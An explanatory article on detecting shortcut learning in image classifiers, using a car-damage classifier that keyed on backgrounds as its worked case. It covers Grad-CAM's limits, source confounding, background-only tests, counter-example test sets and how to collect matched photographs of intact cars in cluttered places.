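# Testing whether an image classifier learned the object or its surroundings: counter-example test sets, with undamaged cars in everyday settings as the worked case

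## The car-damage classifier and what its 95% score could not show

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture one label from a fixed list, such as "damaged" or "undamaged" for a photograph of a car. A developer collects pictures with their correct labels (the training data), and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers match the labels. More than one decision rule can produce that match. If the damaged cars in the collection mostly stand in junkyards, a rule that responds to junkyards will do about as well as one that responds to dents, and the usual accuracy figure may be the same for both. A counter-example test set can distinguish the two rules because it contains pictures for which they give different answers, such as intact cars in a crowded car park.

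In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a rule like the junkyard one a shortcut, meaning a rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails when conditions change. Their examples include networks that label cows correctly on grass but not on a beach, and a pneumonia detector that relied largely on identifying the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the X-ray, and on how common pneumonia was there. An older name is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals unrelated to the sums. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) list several more names, from research communities that seldom cite one another.

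### Two datasets and a heatmap

*My Model Cheated*, by Adarsh Sriuma, describes a practice project that ran into this problem. Sriuma was using PyTorch, a software library for neural networks, to build a car-damage classifier. Sriuma found no ready-made dataset, so he or she merged two, one of damaged cars and one of new cars, in roughly equal numbers so that neither label would dominate. The network was a ResNet-18, a widely used design with 18 layers. After 10 epochs (10 passes through the training data), it reached 95.08% accuracy on the validation data, which are labelled images kept out of training to check the result. The classifier also seemed to handle random pictures from the internet with high confidence.

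Sriuma does not give the size of the validation set. The smallest set that can yield 95.08% has 61 images, 58 of them classified correctly. The real set may have been much larger, but if it was that small, the score has a wide margin of error.

Out of curiosity, Sriuma then ran Grad-CAM, a technique that overlays a heatmap on a picture to show which regions contributed most to the answer. The red areas, which mark the most influential regions, fell on the background instead of on dents, scratches and broken bumpers. The car itself was often blue, the colour for regions with little influence. Heatmaps are weak evidence on their own, but after seeing this one Sriuma went back to the data and found a likely explanation. Most of the damaged cars were in junkyards or at accident sites, among debris, dirt and fences, while most of the undamaged ones came from professional stock photographs with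 clean, smooth backgrounds such as showrooms, open roads and nature.

### Why both rules score alike

The classifier may have learned either of two rules. Sriuma intended it to learn "call the car damaged if the car shows damage". The suspected shortcut is "call the car damaged if the background is messy". Damage and background can combine in four ways, one for each cell of a two-by-two table.

| | Cluttered background | Clean background |
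|---|---|---|
| Damaged car | Agreement cell: wrecks in junkyards and at accident sites. Both rules answer "damaged". | Conflict cell. The intended rule answers "damaged", the shortcut "undamaged". |
| Undamaged car | Conflict cell. The intended rule answers "undamaged", the shortcut "damaged". | Agreement cell: stock photographs. Both rules answer "undamaged". |

In an agreement cell, label and background are paired as they were in training, while in a conflict cell the pairing is reversed. Nearly all the images in Sriuma's two datasets fall in the agreement cells. The validation images came from the same merged collection, so they do too. Sriuma used equal numbers of damaged and undamaged cars, which balanced the rows of the table but did not fill the conflict cells.

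The validation score is weak evidence of which rule the classifier learned. Let *c* be the share of test images that fall in the conflict cells. A classifier that follows the intended rule without error scores 100%. One that follows the shortcut without error is right on every agreement image and wrong on every conflict image, so it scores 1 − *c*. Their scores therefore differ by only *c*. If three of 61 test images were conflict images, *c* would be 4.92%, and a classifier that ignored the cars entirely would score 95.08%. Sriuma does not count the conflict images, so this example is only an illustration. A classifier that responds only to damage, but gets about one car in twenty wrong, could get the same score.

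Sriuma ran an in-distribution test, which uses held-out examples that a developer draws in the same way as the training data. Such a test catches a classifier that has merely memorised its training images, but it cannot separate rules that agree on all the data. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network they trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. At least three rules would have done so: one based on shape, one based on location, and one that counts white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. The people who set the task intended the network to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures marked that as the right rule. When the experimenters broke the link between shape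 and position, performance fell to the level of random guessing, which showed that the network had learned location. This second test was out-of-distribution, because its examples differed from the training data in a systematic way.

Delzer and Bender describe the same problem in ordinary practice. Validation and test splits often contain the same accidental pairings as the training data, so average accuracy stays high while developers choose and tune a model. It may drop sharply only after deployment, when the pairings change.

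A larger dataset or a higher score does not show whether a classifier learned the damage or the surroundings. In *Optimized Car Damage Detection using CNN and Object Detection Model*, Ejaz, Thomas and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to sort car pictures into "damaged" and "clear". They used around 2,600 images from Kaggle, a site where people share datasets, and report 98% accuracy on about 640 further images from the same collection. They picked pictures that varied in angle, lighting and colour, and they rotated, flipped and zoomed the training images to help the network generalise. None of these steps separates the damage from its usual setting, since a rotated picture of a car in a junkyard still shows the junkyard. They do not state whether the damaged and clear cars came from the same source, and they report no test in a different setting. Their classifier could therefore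 score 98% whether it is sound or has the same fault as Sriuma's.

### One dataset per class

All the damaged cars in Sriuma's data came from one dataset and all the undamaged cars from the other, a fault called source confounding. A classifier could therefore label the pictures correctly by recognizing which dataset each came from. It could use the background as a shortcut, or any other trace that a dataset leaves on its pictures, including traces a person can't see.

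Builders who take damaged and undamaged cars from different sources have a practical reason. *CarDD* (Wang, Li and Wu, 2022) lists ten earlier car-damage datasets, most with fewer than 2,000 images. Only two had a class for undamaged cars, and neither was public. The CarDD dataset is public and larger, with 4,000 photographs from Flickr and Shutterstock, but every one shows a damaged car. Anyone who also needs undamaged cars has to get those photographs elsewhere.

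Networks are very good at telling image collections apart. In 2011 Torralba and Efros devised a game called "Name That Dataset", in which a program has to guess which collection a picture came from. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated it with three huge web collections that were built to be broad. Their network was right on 84.7% of held-out images, where blind guessing would get 33.3%, and a tiny version with about 7,000 adjustable numbers scored 72.4%. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a network that identified almost perfectly which of four datasets a chest X-ray came from. A network should therefore easily tell a set of wrecks from a set of new cars in stock photographs.

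The traces can also be invisible. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) noted that twenty human experts in Liu and He's study averaged only 45.4% on the same three-way game, far below the tiny network. That gap would be hard to explain if the task depended on what the pictures showed. Saleknia and Sabokrou found that the collections differ in the original resolution of their images, and that resizing them all to one size leaves faint patterns in the pixels. Networks could use those patterns to name the dataset even for computer-generated images with no meaningful content. They conclude that Liu and He's figure greatly overstates how much the collections differ in subject matter. The developer of a car-damage classifier could therefore match the backgrounds of the two classes by eye and still leave a resolution trace that predicts the label.

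A study of brain scans suggests how high a classifier can score from the source of the images alone. Vangala, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak*, examined a popular public collection in which the scans without a tumour come from one source and the scans with a tumour from others. They gave a simple statistical model only file properties, such as pixel dimensions, file size and compression settings. It separated tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) of 0.959. A ResNet-18, the same design that Sriuma used, reached 0.965 on the images themselves, and the best of nine networks reached 0.989. Vangala and colleagues note that the similar scores do not prove that the networks relied on the source, because the networks never read the file properties. But a score in the high nineties on this collection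 is about as consistent with detecting the source as with detecting tumours. Removing the test images that nearly duplicated training images barely changed the scores and did not change the link between source and diagnosis.

In *Cross-Dataset Generalization in Breast MRI Tumor Classification via Class-Wise Dataset Mixing*, Dadrast and Usefi (2026) deliberately took all their tumour images from one breast-scan dataset and all their tumour-free images from another. They trained two networks of different design on these images and tested them on a third dataset containing both classes. Accuracy was 0.50 and 0.53, close to chance, because the networks labelled nearly every image as a tumour. Dadrast and Usefi then retrained the same two designs with both classes from both sources, and accuracy on the third dataset rose to 0.85 and 0.89. The mixed training set also added new kinds of image, including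 tumour-free slices from cancer patients, so breaking the link between class and source may not account for the whole gain. If Sriuma's classifier also learned to recognise the dataset instead of the damage, we would expect its answers on images from outside the two collections it was trained on to have little to do with the state of the car.

A developer who suspects source confounding can relabel the images by dataset and train the same kind of network to predict the dataset. *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026) applies this check to three collections of breast X-rays. On Sriuma's data the check would be uninformative, because the dataset labels and the damage labels divide the images in the same way. It would need a second source of either intact or damaged cars.

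### One edited photograph and an empty cell

Sriuma tested the suspicion directly, and with the right kind of test. Sriuma started with a photograph of a damaged car that the classifier had labelled correctly, then used Photoshop to replace the messy background with a smooth white gradient, like a showroom's. The classifier changed its label to "undamaged".

The damage was still in the picture, so a classifier that followed the intended rule would have kept its answer. In the table, the edit moved the car from the top left cell, where damage and background agree, to the top right, where they conflict. Sriuma concludes that the classifier "wasn't looking at the car at all". One picture is not enough evidence for that, because a classifier that used both damage and background would also change its answer sometimes. The picture does show that, for this car, the new background or some flaw introduced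 by the editing was enough to change the answer. How often this would happen across a hundred damaged cars is unknown.

The bottom left cell is empty because Sriuma reports no test of undamaged cars against cluttered backgrounds. The post ends by suggesting either using an object detector to confine the classifier to a box around the car or removing all backgrounds before training. Either remedy might work, but Sriuma would have no good way to find out without pictures from both conflict cells, because the validation score was already 95% with the fault in place.

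The empty cell also matters because the shortcut produces a different error there. The shortcut misses damage when a damaged car is on a clean background, but it raises a false alarm when an intact car is in a cluttered place. In real use, many intact cars would be in cluttered places and few would be in front of a white gradient. Ejaz and colleagues intend their system for garages, parking spaces and second-hand sales, and they put the damaged-or-clear classifier first because they expect many undamaged cars.

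Filling the cell takes no image editing, since intact cars are easy to find in everyday settings (ordinary, visually busy places such as car parks, driveways and streets). The setting has to be cluttered as well as outdoors, with other vehicles, fences, bins or shopfronts around the car, for the two rules to give different answers. Sriuma's stock pictures already included open roads and natural scenery, so an intact car on an empty coast road belongs in the same agreement cell as one in a showroom, and both rules classify it as undamaged.

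## From a suspicion to predictions that can fail

Sriuma suspected a shortcut after looking at a heatmap and the training pictures. A developer can also hide the object and see how well a classifier does with what is left. These methods are good for suggesting shortcuts, but they cannot establish that a classifier follows one. To establish that, the developer has to write down what the suspected rule and its rivals each predict for the same new pictures, before the classifier sees them.

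### What a Grad-CAM heatmap can and cannot show

ResNet-18 is a convolutional network, which means that its layers pass small pattern detectors over the whole picture. The last such layer produces a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each recording how strongly one detector responded at each position. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, describe how to turn these maps into a heatmap for one class, such as "damaged". The program first computes gradients, which measure how much the score for "damaged" would rise if a detector's response at one position rose slightly. It averages the gradients over all positions to get one weight per map. Then it adds up the maps, each multiplied by its weight, and sets negative totals to zero:

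αₖ = (1/Z) · Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

heat(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ · Aₖ(i, j))

Here *y* is the score for the class, Aₖ(i, j) is the response of detector *k* at position (i, j), αₖ is the weight of that detector's map, and Z is the number of positions. The program then stretches the grid to cover the photograph.

Each step loses information. For ResNet-18 at its usual input size, the grid has only 7 × 7 squares, so a crumpled bumper and the gravel in front of it can share a square. Each map has a single weight for the whole picture, so heat marks where a useful detector is active, which may not be where a change would alter the answer. Setting negative totals to zero hides any evidence against the class.

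Selvaraju and colleagues checked their heatmaps against a more direct method, covering one patch of a picture at a time and recording how much the score changed. Over 2,510 images, the rank correlation between the two was 0.254, where 1 means the same ordering and 0 means no relation. Three earlier methods did worse, at 0.168 to 0.220, but 0.254 is still low. A red background in Sriuma's heatmap is therefore only weak evidence of how the score would change if someone replaced that background.

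A heatmap can still lead a developer to a real fault. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 search-engine images of each. It did well on validation images from the same search engine but scored 82% in testing. The heatmaps centred on faces and hairstyles, so the team checked the gender balance of the search results and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The network also mistook several female doctors for nurses and several male nurses for doctors. After the team added more female doctors and male nurses, keeping the class sizes the same, a retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test set. The counts and the errors are stronger evidence of the fault than the heatmaps, because the errors involved people who did not fit the gender pattern in the search results.

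Researchers can check heatmaps against a known answer by planting a shortcut. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a network that learned to treat a white square in the corner as the sign of an automobile. The hottest point of the Grad-CAM map always fell inside the square when it was present, and still fell in that corner 92% of the time when it was absent. This is presented as a strength of Grad-CAM, because the map exposes the shortcut even when the square is missing. It also means that a heatmap can highlight a region that contains nothing of interest.

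The opposite error occurs too. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by an artificial red patch and then misclassified a sheep as a cow. The Grad-CAM map mainly highlighted the sheep, presumably because the patch was missing and a heatmap can't highlight something that isn't in the picture. This is only one picture, but the same problem could easily arise with cars. If a classifier labels a wreck in a showroom as undamaged because it detects no clutter, the heatmap may still centre on the car.

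Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a larger test with X-rays and dog photographs. They planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to other images and counted how often the network's answer switched to that class. They treated networks that switched more than 85% of the time as faulty and those that switched less than 10% as normal. They tested four heatmap methods, but not Grad-CAM.

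The maps marked the tag when a faulty network was given images containing it, but they also tended to mark it when the network was normal. Adebayo and colleagues compared the normal networks' maps with an ideal map that marks only the tag. Average similarity scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.81, on a scale where 0.5 to 0.7 counts as moderate. All four methods did poorly on the blurred background, the planted cue most like Sriuma's smooth showrooms.

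The same team asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend using a dog-breed classifier. No explanation method led people to reject the faulty classifier conclusively without a warning about possible cues, and even with a warning, only people using TCAV rejected it. TCAV measures how much an answer depends on a concept that the user names in advance, rather than producing a heatmap. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanation methods when the user does not know the cue, and rates some of them more favorably. A developer who can test the classifier directly does not need to settle that dispute.

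*Explaining Basketball Shot Classifications with Grad-CAM* (2026) reports a partial step toward a direct test. The study blurred the regions of video clips that the heatmaps highlighted and measured the change in accuracy. The results indicated that the network used the highlighted pixels. But in three-fifths of the three-point shots examined, the highlighted regions included some of the courtside crowd, and the study could not completely rule out a shortcut.

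Some cues, such as a resolution trace, are invisible and cover the whole picture, so a heatmap has no location to mark. Achara, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*, point out that most heatmap analyses examine one image at a time and assume that a person could see the cue. Clustering many heatmaps can reveal strategies that no single map shows, but Delzer and Bender found that one tool that does this, SpRAy, struggled with complex cues and with severe imbalance between groups. Sriuma's data have this imbalance, since the conflict cells are nearly empty.

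### Looking through the data

A developer can also look for shortcuts without examining the network's internals, by listing everything that goes with each label in the training pictures. Sriuma noticed the junkyards and the showrooms. Newness and lighting are other candidates in the same two datasets, because the undamaged cars came from a collection of new cars and were professionally lit. Inspecting the pictures can show that a cue predicts the label, which a shortcut requires, but people find only the cues they think to look for. Software can lengthen the list. In *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) rank candidate cues using generated edits that flip a classifier's answer.

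A very simple model can help reveal a shortcut in the data even when nobody suspects a particular cue. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, reason that a network too small to learn the intended rule should do badly unless the data contain a shortcut. On handwritten digits whose colour was correlated with the digit, a one-layer model scored 97.0% and a deep network 99.9%. On ordinary digits without the colour cue, the one-layer model fell to 61.7% and the deep network to 38.4%.

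A small gap between the two models needs careful interpretation, because a simple model can also come close to a deep one when the task is easy. When all the digits were ordinary, the one-layer model scored 90.8% and the deep network 99.6%. Finding a dent is harder, so if a one-layer model came near 95% on Sriuma's pictures, it would be hard to believe that it had done so by finding dents. The score still wouldn't show which easy cue it had found, or whether the ResNet-18 used the same one.

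### Classifiers that see only the background

A more targeted check is to hide the object and keep the label. Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues did this for eight collections of plant and farm images in *Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification* (2026). They trained four networks of different design on whole images from each collection, then tested them without retraining on 20 × 20 pixel patches from the four corners and the centre of each test image. Most patches showed soil, sky, other vegetation or a laboratory surface, though some, especially at the centre, included part of the plant. The table gives the averages over the networks and patch positions.

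| Collection | Classes | Whole images | Patches | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 2 | 92.2% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| DeepWeeds | 9 | 68.1% | 51.7% | 11.1% |
| OpenSprayer | 2 | 93.4% | 70.2% | 50.0% |
| Cassava | 5 | 71.3% | 33.6% | 20.0% |
| Sugarcane | 11 | 77.5% | 16.9% | 9.1% |
| PlantVillage | 15 | 87.5% | 12.9% | 6.7% |
| Oxford-102 | 102 | 86.2% | 1.7% | 0.98% |
| PlantDoc | 27 | 44.0% | 3.7% | 3.7% |

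Unequal class sizes explain part of the high scores in the WeedCrop row. If one class makes up most of a test set, a network that gives that answer to every patch will score far above "chance". Dalal and colleagues therefore repeated the test with equal numbers from each class. On DeepWeeds, the patch scores fell to about chance. On WeedCrop, two of the four networks fell to almost exactly 50%, and their other scores match those of a classifier that gives one answer to everything. The other two stayed above chance. On OpenSprayer, all four networks stayed above chance, so those backgrounds do carry information about the label. The balanced sets came from a single random draw, and Dalal and colleagues did not measure how much another draw would have changed the results.

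Even a sound result of this kind shows only that a cue is available, not that a network uses it. The PlantVillage collection, for example, shows leaves against plain laboratory backgrounds. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, cite an earlier experiment in which a model trained on eight background pixels per image reached 49%, where chance was 2.6%. So the backgrounds carry a good deal of information about the label. Yet the networks in the table, trained on whole images from the same collection, scored only 12.9% on the patches.

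*Background Bias Assessment and Mitigation in Plant Disease Detection* (2026) adds the missing comparison, also on PlantVillage. Its network scored 98.97% on the original images, 23.58% on the background alone and 96.62% on the leaf alone. Leaf outlines left behind by imperfect masking may explain part of the 23.58%. Taking away the background cost the network only 2.35 percentage points, so it could get something from the background but hardly needed it. (The study set out to reduce background bias, so other networks may need the background more.)

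The equivalent check on Sriuma's data would be to cut out the cars and test the classifier on the empty junkyards and showrooms. It would probably score well, but that would only show that it can tell a junkyard from a showroom when it has nothing else to go on. It might still rely on the dents when the car is in the picture.

### Five rules that fit the same training data

To find out which cue a classifier uses, a developer needs pictures for which the candidate rules give different answers. In the star-and-moon example from Geirhos and colleagues, the training pictures show stars that are larger than moons and never in the same corners, so shape, location and the number of white pixels all separate the two. If a full-sized star appears in a moon's corner, the shape and pixel-counting rules give "star", but the location rule gives "moon". If a star appears in its usual corner but is smaller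 than a moon, the shape and location rules give "star", but the pixel-counting rule gives "moon".

These two pictures separate all three rules. A shrunken star in a moon's corner would be a worse choice, although it looks like a tougher test. The location and pixel-counting rules would both give "moon", so a failure wouldn't show which of them the classifier was using.

For Sriuma's classifier, at least five rules fit the training data:

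- Damage: call the car damaged if it shows damage. This is the intended rule.
- Clutter: call it damaged if the background is messy.
- Source: call it damaged if the picture has the technical traces of the wreck collection, such as its resolution or compression, or lacks the studio light of the stock photographs.
- Age: call it damaged if it is an old car, or a model that is common among the wrecks.
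- Unfamiliarity: call it damaged unless the picture closely resembles the stock photographs of intact cars.

The unfamiliarity rule fits the training data as well as the others do. The stock photographs are fairly uniform, so a network could learn what they look like and put everything else in the other class.

The next table lists each rule's prediction for five test pictures. The first four are ordinary phone photographs, and the table assumes that their files resemble those in the wreck collection more than those in the stock collection. The damaged car is a recent model. The recompressed picture is a stock photograph that the classifier labeled undamaged before it was resaved at the wreck collection's resolution and compression.

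| Test picture | Damage | Clutter | Source | Age | Unfamiliarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact new car, cluttered yard | undamaged | damaged | damaged | undamaged | damaged |
| Intact old car, clean wall | undamaged | undamaged | damaged | damaged | unclear |
| Damaged car, studio | damaged | undamaged | depends on the trace | undamaged | damaged |
| Intact new car, tidy but unfamiliar place | undamaged | undamaged | damaged | undamaged | damaged |
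| Recompressed stock photograph | undamaged | undamaged | damaged | undamaged | undamaged |

The obvious test picture, the intact car in the cluttered yard, is not enough on its own. If the classifier calls that car damaged, that is evidence against the damage and age rules, but the clutter, source and unfamiliarity rules all predict the mistake. An intact new car in a tidy but unfamiliar place, such as an empty sports hall, separates clutter from the other two, because only the clutter rule predicts "undamaged". The recompressed stock photograph then separates source from unfamiliarity, because only the file has changed. However, it tests only the file traces, so a classifier that responds to studio light would still call the car undamaged. In the studio picture, the light points to "undamaged" and the phone's file to "damaged", so the source rule makes no single prediction.

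The photo of an undamaged old car in front of a clean wall tests whether the classifier treats age as a sign of damage. A developer who photographed only new cars in car parks could see no false alarms and miss a classifier that labels every old hatchback as damaged.

The same rules can be applied to Sriuma's edited photograph, where the answer changed to "undamaged" after a white gradient replaced the junkyard. The clutter rule predicts this change. The damage and age rules predict no change, because the car stayed the same. The unfamiliarity rule also predicts no change, because a wreck on a white gradient looks nothing like a stock photograph of an intact car. The source rule might predict the change, since Photoshop saved a new file with a smooth, studio-like background. Clutter and source are therefore the best candidates among these five pure rules, though a real network may well combine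 several of them, in which case its answers won't exactly match any column.

### Why a shortcut should score below chance

In a good conflict cell, a classifier that relies on the background can score below chance. Suppose a classifier ignores the car and recognises clutter correctly in 95% of pictures. It scores 95% in the agreement cells but only 5% in the conflict cells, where recognising the background correctly gives the wrong label. Random guessing would score about 50%. In general, a classifier that relies only on the cue and recognises it correctly with probability *q* scores *q* in the agreement cells and 1 − *q* in the conflict cells.

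Poor light, odd angles and an unfamiliar camera can all make damage harder to see. They might lower the accuracy of a classifier that has learned to recognize damage from 95% to 70%, or at worst close to chance, but they don't explain why it would be wrong most of the time on both intact and damaged cars. A score far below 50% across both conflict cells means that something in the pictures is causing the wrong answers, and the developer chose pictures whose backgrounds would mislead a classifier that relies on them.

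Removing a cue has a different effect from reversing it. Geirhos and colleagues only removed the location cue, so their network fell to random guessing and no lower. If they had put every star in a moon's corner and every moon in a star's corner, a rule based only on location would have got every picture wrong. Dagaev and colleagues tested both removal and reversal. They added a small coloured line or a faint noise pattern to 30% of the training images in each class. Their "congruent" test images paired each class with the same cue as in training, the "neutral" ones had no added cue and the "incongruent" ones had the cue of the opposite class. After ordinary training, the networks scored very high on the congruent images and low on the incongruent ones. HANS, a test set for language models, reverses a cue in the same way.

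The reversed cue has to be about as strong as it was in training. Two parked cars on a swept street don't look much like a junkyard, so a classifier that relies on clutter may still correctly label the car undamaged. The developer would then wrongly conclude that the classifier judges the car rather than its surroundings.

Results from one conflict cell alone can also mislead. A classifier that calls every car damaged scores 0% on intact cars in cluttered places, and so does one that relies only on clutter. Damaged cars in clean places distinguish the two, because the first classifier scores 100% on them and the second scores 0%. Intact cars in car parks matter more for everyday use, but a developer also needs some damaged cars in clean places to interpret failures on the intact cars.

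Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, build conflict into the formal definition of a shortcut. In the car case, their definition uses two sets of image pairs. One set holds pairs that differ in clutter but match in damage, and the other holds pairs that differ in damage but match in clutter. For each set they take the share of pairs to which the classifier gives the same answer, minus the share that truly have the same label. Call the results S(clutter) and S(damage). The shortcut bias is then

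(S(damage) − S(clutter)) / 2

A classifier that follows only clutter gives two different answers for every pair that differs in clutter, even though the labels match, so S(clutter) = 0 − 1 = −1. It gives the same answer twice for every pair that differs in damage, even though the labels differ, so S(damage) = 1 − 0 = 1. Its bias is 1. A classifier that follows damage without error scores 0 on both sets and has a bias of 0.

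Li and colleagues also prove that, if some feature defines the label perfectly, any classifier with an accuracy strictly between 0 and 100% has some shortcut feature by this definition. It is therefore almost uninformative to say that a real classifier uses a shortcut, but a test can refute the more specific claim that it uses clutter.

### How much one photograph is worth

Real classifiers make mistakes whichever rule they follow, so a single wrong answer does not refute the damage rule, but it can shift the odds. Suppose a classifier following the damage rule would raise a false alarm on 5% of intact cars in cluttered places, and one following the clutter rule would do so on 90%. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observed answer under one rule divided by its probability under the other.

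If the classifier calls one such car damaged, that answer is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18 times as likely under the clutter rule as under the damage rule. If it correctly calls the car undamaged, that answer is 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5 times as likely under the damage rule as under the clutter rule. A developer multiplies the ratio by their prior odds. Someone who thought the damage rule four times as likely as the clutter rule would, after one false alarm, think the clutter rule 18 / 4 = 4.5 times as likely as the damage rule.

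These figures depend on the assumed rates. Shadows and reflections in a car park can look like dents, so even a classifier that relies on damage might raise false alarms on 20% of the cars there. One false alarm would then favour the clutter explanation by only 4.5 to 1. We can't check the assumed rates against the 5% error rate on Sriuma's validation images, because those images contain few or no intact cars in such places.

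The ratio also compares only the two rules used to calculate it. If the source rule would produce false alarms on 90% of the same photographs, a false alarm can't distinguish it from the clutter rule, and the developer needs photographs taken in the tidy, unfamiliar place instead. Mixed rules cause a similar problem. Suppose ten photographs give six false alarms and four correct answers. Multiplying the ratios gives 18⁶ / 9.5⁴, or about 4,200 to 1 in favor of clutter over damage. But a classifier with a false-alarm rate of 60%, perhaps because it uses both cues, would produce that result about 22 times as often as the pure clutter rule. That comparison exaggerates the mixed rule's advantage because the 60% rate was taken from the result itself, but the mixed rule is still a better description than either pure rule.

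Multiplying the ratios assumes that the answers are independent once the rule is fixed, meaning that if we knew which rule the classifier followed, its answer on one photograph would not help us predict its answer on the next. Ten photographs of one car in one car park break this assumption, because a single odd reflection on the door could cause all ten false alarms. Multiplying 18 by itself ten times would give odds of about 3.6 trillion to 1, even though the ten photographs together may provide little more evidence than the first one, which gives 18 to 1.

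## Collecting real photographs for the test

Anyone with a phone can photograph fifty intact cars in car parks in an afternoon, but a careless set could easily give the wrong answer. A few of the cars will have scratches that nobody noticed. Most will be dirtier than the cars in stock photographs, and the photographer has to stand closer in a crowded car park. If the classifier then raises false alarms, the scratches, dirt or closer framing may be the cause, rather than the clutter around the cars. Most of the work is in ruling out these other explanations before running the classifier.

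### Choosing the cars and the places

The developer starts by writing an inclusion rule that defines exactly which pictures belong in the cell. Without one, the developer may be tempted after a false alarm to decide that the car was a bit scratched after all. For intact cars in cluttered places, the rule might require a complete passenger car with one whole side in view, no dents, cracks or missing parts, no scratch longer than a finger, and at least three other objects in the frame, such as vehicles, bins or fences. The limit on scratches has to match the training labels. If some cars in the damaged collection have only a light scratch, a car with a light scratch can't count as undamaged in the test. Borderline cars go into a separate folder and are left out of the results.

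The places should range from tidy to very cluttered, such as a bare wall, an empty car park, a street with a few parked cars, a full supermarket car park, and a builder's yard with pallets, mud and scrap. If clutter causes the false alarms, they should become more common as the places become more cluttered. If the classifier is responding to phone files or to anything unfamiliar, the false-alarm rate will already be high at the bare wall and change little after that. The builder's yard should be about as cluttered as the junkyards in the training data. To check this, the developer can mix the new photographs with some of the junkyard pictures, cover the cars with grey boxes, and ask two people to rate the clutter in each picture.

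Someone then has to check that each car is undamaged, and a photograph is a poor basis for that. When Wang and colleagues built CarDD, one group marked the damage on high-resolution pictures and another on low-resolution ones, and the second group missed some small, blurry damage. Walking round the car is safer. Wiping a dark mark shows whether it is dirt, and stepping sideways shows whether a bright streak is a reflection, because a reflection, unlike a dent, slides along the panel as the viewer moves. A dirty but undamaged car can stay in the set, but the developer should record the dirt and photograph some cars before and after a wash.

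Another way to get reliable labels is to use cars that someone else has just checked. In *Convolutional Neural Networks for vehicle damage detection*, Van Ruitenbeek and Bhulai (2022) sampled 50 undamaged vehicles from those on their way to a dealer or customer. Nobody had detected damage in these vehicles, so the researchers were "almost certain" of the labels. Cars on delivery are probably newer and cleaner than average, though, so testing on them would not show whether a classifier treats old cars as damaged.

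At least one person who hasn't seen the classifier's answers should check the labels again. In *SOCAR*, Seo, Park and Chung used a faster method to label photographs taken by car-sharing customers. They trained a network on 500 hand-labelled pictures per class, used it to propose labels for the rest, and asked people to confirm or reject each proposal. This saves a lot of time with training data but is risky for a test set, because a person who sees the proposed label "defect" may look for a defect and mistake a shadow for one. Rechecking only the pictures that the classifier got wrong creates a similar bias. Some of those cars will turn out to have small scratches, and removing them lowers the false-alarm rate, while equally scratched cars that the classifier labelled undamaged stay in the test set. Any recheck should therefore cover every picture or a random sample.

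The test should contain no cars or sites from the training data. A random split does not guarantee this. Van Ruitenbeek and Bhulai had an average of eight pictures per damage file, many showing the same damage from different angles, so they assigned whole files to either training or validation. For the car test, the developer should also assign all pictures from the same place to either training or testing, since a network could learn to associate a particular fence with wrecks.

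### Matching the pictures

Matching means making the groups of pictures being compared alike in everything except the suspected cue. The main comparison here is between intact cars in tidy places and intact cars in cluttered ones. Both groups need the same mix of makes and ages, the car should fill about the same share of the frame, and the angles and light should be similar. These factors tend to differ between the groups unless somebody controls them. For example, cars outside a builder's yard are probably older than cars outside an office, and low sun causes hard reflections in an open car park but not in an underground one.

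The developer can easily remove some of these differences by using one phone for every picture and copying the original files off it. (Many messaging apps compress pictures again, so a group sent through one would carry different file traces from the other group.) Other differences, such as the car's age and type, need balancing, so for each ten-year-old hatchback in the yard, the developer photographs a similar one by the wall.

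Van Ruitenbeek and Bhulai's results suggest how much an unmatched source can matter. They trained the same kind of damage detector on two collections of photographs, one from the web and one from the files of the Dutch company Pon, and tested each detector on both. They scored the detectors by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a detector locates and names damage.

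| Training pictures | Tested on web pictures | Tested on company pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 0.413 | 0.159 |
| Company files | 0.170 | 0.332 |

Each detector's score fell by about half or more on the other collection, although both collections show damaged cars. The web pictures had higher resolution and dirtier cars, and the company's pictures had more reflections. A developer who took the tidy pictures from one such source and the cluttered pictures from the other could see a large gap in scores that clutter didn't cause.

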